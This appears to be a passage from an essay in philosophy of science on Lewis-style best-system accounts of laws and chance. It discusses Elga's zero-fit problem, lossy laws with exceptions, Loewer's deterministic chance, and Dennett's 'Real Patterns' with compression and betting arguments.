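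Some of Lewis's followers would rather do without natural properties. Schrenk (2014), in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, and, independently, Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender propose choosing a best system separately for each vocabulary, such as that of physics, chemistry or biology. People choose the vocabulary, but the patterns that show up in it don't depend on people. Schrenk accepts that what counts as a law is then relative to a vocabulary. If two biologists use slightly different sets of concepts and get different best systems, neither system's laws are the true laws of biology in any further sense. Sider (2025), in *Accept No Substitutes*, rejects these "lite" versions and defends natural properties, arguing that they don't open a troubling gap between laws and the aims of physics.

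### When every history has probability zero

If the tosses go on forever, fit no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose a tenth of the tosses land heads in the long run. The system that sets the chance of heads at 1/2 gives the first n results a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The whole history can't be more probable than its first n results, however large n is, so its probability is 0. The same reasoning gives 0 under the system that sets the chance at 1/10, so both systems have the same fit. Elga calls this the zero-fit problem and credits Ned Hall and Nick Bostrom with noticing it. The problem also arises for a single radioactive atom, which can decay at any of a continuous range of moments.

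Lewis sometimes wrote that such chances are infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Mathematicians can replace an ordinary probability distribution with one that gives every possible history an infinitesimal probability and differs from the original by at most an infinitesimal. But Elga shows that each distribution has many such replacements, and that one can be chosen to give the actual history any infinitesimal probability. A version of the system that sets the chance of heads at 1/2 can therefore fit better than a version of the system that sets it at 1/10, even though only a tenth of the tosses land heads.

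He suggests testing systems on many simple truths about the world instead of on its complete history. The idea comes from Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who call a world typical of a probability distribution if no simply expressible truth about that world has probability 0. For example, "In the long run, a tenth of the tosses land heads" has probability 1 under the system that gives heads a chance of 1/10 and probability 0 under the system that gives it 1/2. One system fits better than another if it gives such truths predominantly higher probabilities. This is close to Kolmogorov's idea that data should be typical of their model, and it likewise depends on the language used to judge which truths are simple.

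Elga doesn't define "predominantly", and he accepts that for some pairs of systems, neither may be clearly better. In this example one could also compare running totals. After n tosses, the system with 1/10 needs about 0.53n fewer bits, and the difference grows without limit. But both methods depend on the order of the tosses. Rearranging infinitely many heads and tails can produce any long-run frequency, and a world with events scattered through space has no single obvious order.

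### Laws that are false in places

Suppose a string of a billion bits alternates perfectly except at one place. A system can specify that place, which takes 30 bits. It can assign every place a one-in-a-billion chance of an exception, in which case encoding the string takes 31 bits, plus a few to state the rate. Or it can describe the string as alternating everywhere, which is wrong at one place.

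Lewis didn't allow the last option, because everything in his systems had to be true. David Braddon-Mitchell proposed relaxing this rule in *Lossy Laws* (2001). The title refers to lossy data compression, which makes a file much smaller by dropping some detail. If laws are compressed descriptions of the world, a law that is false in a few places may be worth having because it is much shorter than an exact one. *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics* treats laws as compression algorithms and exceptions as compression artefacts, like the blotches around sharp edges in a heavily compressed photograph.

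Schrenk prefers to keep the laws true by writing the exceptions into them. He imagines a demon who makes Coulomb's law of electric force fail inside a sphere one nanometre wide for one nanosecond. Nothing else distinguishes this region from others where the law holds, so no general description can pick it out, and the law has to include its coordinates. Lewis allowed in 1973 that a law with such a clause might still be simple and strong enough to count as a law. Schrenk adds that a probabilistic law is simpler, because it needn't list the exceptions, while the law with coordinates is stronger. Which one belongs in the best system depends on the rest of the system.

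A lossy law such as "strictly alternates" is only a few bits shorter than a probabilistic law such as "alternates, with 5% errors", because it leaves out the error rate, which is useful information. The error rate tells a bettor which odds to refuse, whereas someone who trusts the lossy law should bet against an exception at any odds and will lose the whole stake when one occurs. The lossy law also has a likelihood of 0 because the data contain exceptions, so its defenders have to count mistakes instead of bits and decide how many to allow. No single exception refutes the probabilistic law, which loses fit only if exceptions turn out to be much more or less common than it predicts.

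The lossy law, "alternates", does have the advantage of claiming less, because it leaves the origin of the exceptions open. "Alternates, with 5% errors", taken as a statement about chance, implies that each exception could have failed to happen, which may be false if a hidden rule fixes the exceptions.

### Chance in a deterministic world

Lewis and Karl Popper both said that a world with deterministic laws could not contain chances other than 0 and 1. Emery's *Chance and Determinism* illustrates the intuition behind this view with a horse race. If it is already settled that Always Dreaming will win, a rival can't have a 1/2 chance of winning.

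Lewis's version of the Principal Principle also rules out chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. It lets people use any information about the past and the laws alongside their knowledge of the chances. In such a world, the complete past and the laws together imply whether an event will happen. Someone who had all this information would have to expect the event to degree 1 or 0, so no other number could be its chance.

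Loewer argued against Lewis in *Determinism and Chance* (2001), using Lewis's own account of laws. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so if an ice cube is in a glass of warm water, they imply that for some exact arrangements of the molecules the ice will grow and the water will get warmer. Physicists explain why nobody sees this by saying that such arrangements are extremely improbable. Loewer objects that this probability couldn't explain why the ice melts if it only measured people's ignorance.

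Loewer adopts the philosopher David Albert's three postulates. The first is Newton's laws. The second is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which roughly means a highly ordered one. The third is a uniform probability distribution over all the exact states compatible with such a beginning. Loewer argues that these postulates are a good candidate for the best system. The distribution is simple to state and makes familiar processes, such as the melting of ice and the spreading of gases, overwhelmingly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* notes that specifying the exact initial state might describe the world more accurately, but would be far more complex.

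The doubling map with a random starting number has the same structure, but its rule saved no bits. Newton's laws save many bits because the same few equations cover ice, gases and planets, which would otherwise each need their own law.

Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics also needs a probability distribution over the particles' starting positions. Loewer points out that the usual distribution rules out sending signals faster than light, while others would allow it. The ban on such signals looks like a law, and it would be strange if it held only because of what people don't know.

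Lewis assumed that chances always come from laws of the form "if history up to now is h, the chance of e is x". Loewer sees no reason for this restriction once the best system is allowed to contain probabilities. But he also has to rule out the use of complete information about the past, or the argument from the Principal Principle succeeds. A chance of 1/2 for a tossed coin is then a guide for someone with an ordinary description of the toss, but someone who knew the exact state of every molecule should ignore it. Opponents will say that such a chance is a measure of ignorance after all.

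Loewer can answer that the distribution belongs in the best summary whether or not anybody is ignorant. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "chance". According to *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, opponents will probably accept its opening claims about chance, or at least a suitable translation of them. Loewer himself admits to an unease that goes beyond terminology, because a statistical pattern in the initial state of the universe seems to need an explanation more than it provides one.

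### Two patterns in the same data

Lewis's account requires one balance between simplicity and fit, but Daniel Dennett thinks the right balance depends on who is using the description. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) shows six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that draws five black bars and then adds noise. A frame can be described dot by dot in 900 bits, as "bar code, except at dots 57, 88, ...", or as "bar code with 25% noise". Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if it allows some description shorter than the 900 bits, whether or not anyone has found it. At 25% noise, an ideal code that uses the bars takes about 730 bits. At 50% noise, using the bars saves nothing, and Dennett accepts that the pattern is gone, even though the same program drew the frame.

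The bars can also be real even if nothing drew them. For another set of frames, Dennett scattered dots around five centres, then repeatedly applied a rule that gives neighbouring dots the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appeared. He thinks that even somebody who knows how the result came about can rationally call it a bar code.

He then imagines two observers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, and expects to be wrong 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own pattern takes much less work to use, and that he is getting just as rich by making more bets.

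Jones's reply holds only if Jones can bet much more often than Brown. At even odds, a gambler who always stakes the best fraction of his money doubles it about every 12 bets with Jones's error rate and about every 1.4 bets with Brown's, so Jones has to bet more than eight times as often to keep up. Jones is better off if Brown's calculations take a minute and Jones's take a second, but Brown is better off if there are only a few dots to bet on.

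Purpose therefore decides which pattern to use. A realist can answer that it doesn't decide which is true, because the two descriptions are compatible. A third of the dots depart from the bar code, and a twentieth depart from Brown's finer pattern. The descriptions conflict only if Jones adds that the departures from the bar code happen purely by chance, in which case Brown's success proves him wrong. The two-part code also ranks the patterns without reference to anyone's purposes. For one frame, Brown's pattern gives the shorter total if it takes less than about 565 bits more to state than the bar code. With enough further dots, it gives the shorter total however many bits it takes to state, as long as that number is finite.

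Even someone who knows an exact law can be better off predicting with a noisy pattern. In the Game of Life, one can in principle build a computer that plays chess, and the writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need about 10¹³ cells. An observer who recognizes the chess player can predict its next move by working out what a good player would do, which is far easier than updating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. The prediction will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or a stray object may damage the machine.

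In Dennett's harder case, two people interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, including about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can find a pattern in these errors that would improve their own interpretation. Dennett concludes that there need be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs, in which case the choice would be up to the observer. He still rejects some patterns, such as those of astrology, because people have got rich by selling them but never by betting on them.

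Here neither pattern refines the other, so the answer to Jones doesn't apply directly. But someone could use both interpretations at once. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they are wrong in only about 6% of the cases where they agree. Someone who bets heavily when they agree and lightly when they don't will do better than either interpreter alone. A realist can take this as a sign that each interpreter had found only part of what there was to find. Dennett could reply that the combination gives even odds where the two disagree, and so gives no reason to prefer either account of what Ella believes.

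Other realists want a stricter test than compression. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, and argues that a short program can compute the interpretation if the pattern is well instantiated. The Bactra Review of *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett considers a single signal. Reproducing only the statistics of a source is easier, since one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. The review mentions a technique, developed by the physicist James Crutchfield, for building the smallest model that predicts as well as is possible from the signal alone. It notes that nobody had yet proved this model to be unique, but Crutchfield and Shalizi published a proof in 2001. For a source that alternates between 0 and 1 with independent 5% errors, the model tracks which digit should come next and treats the errors as random.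 This gives a realist one preferred division between pattern and noise, provided that predictive power comes before brevity, though Jones, who has only a second for each bet, would still put brevity first.
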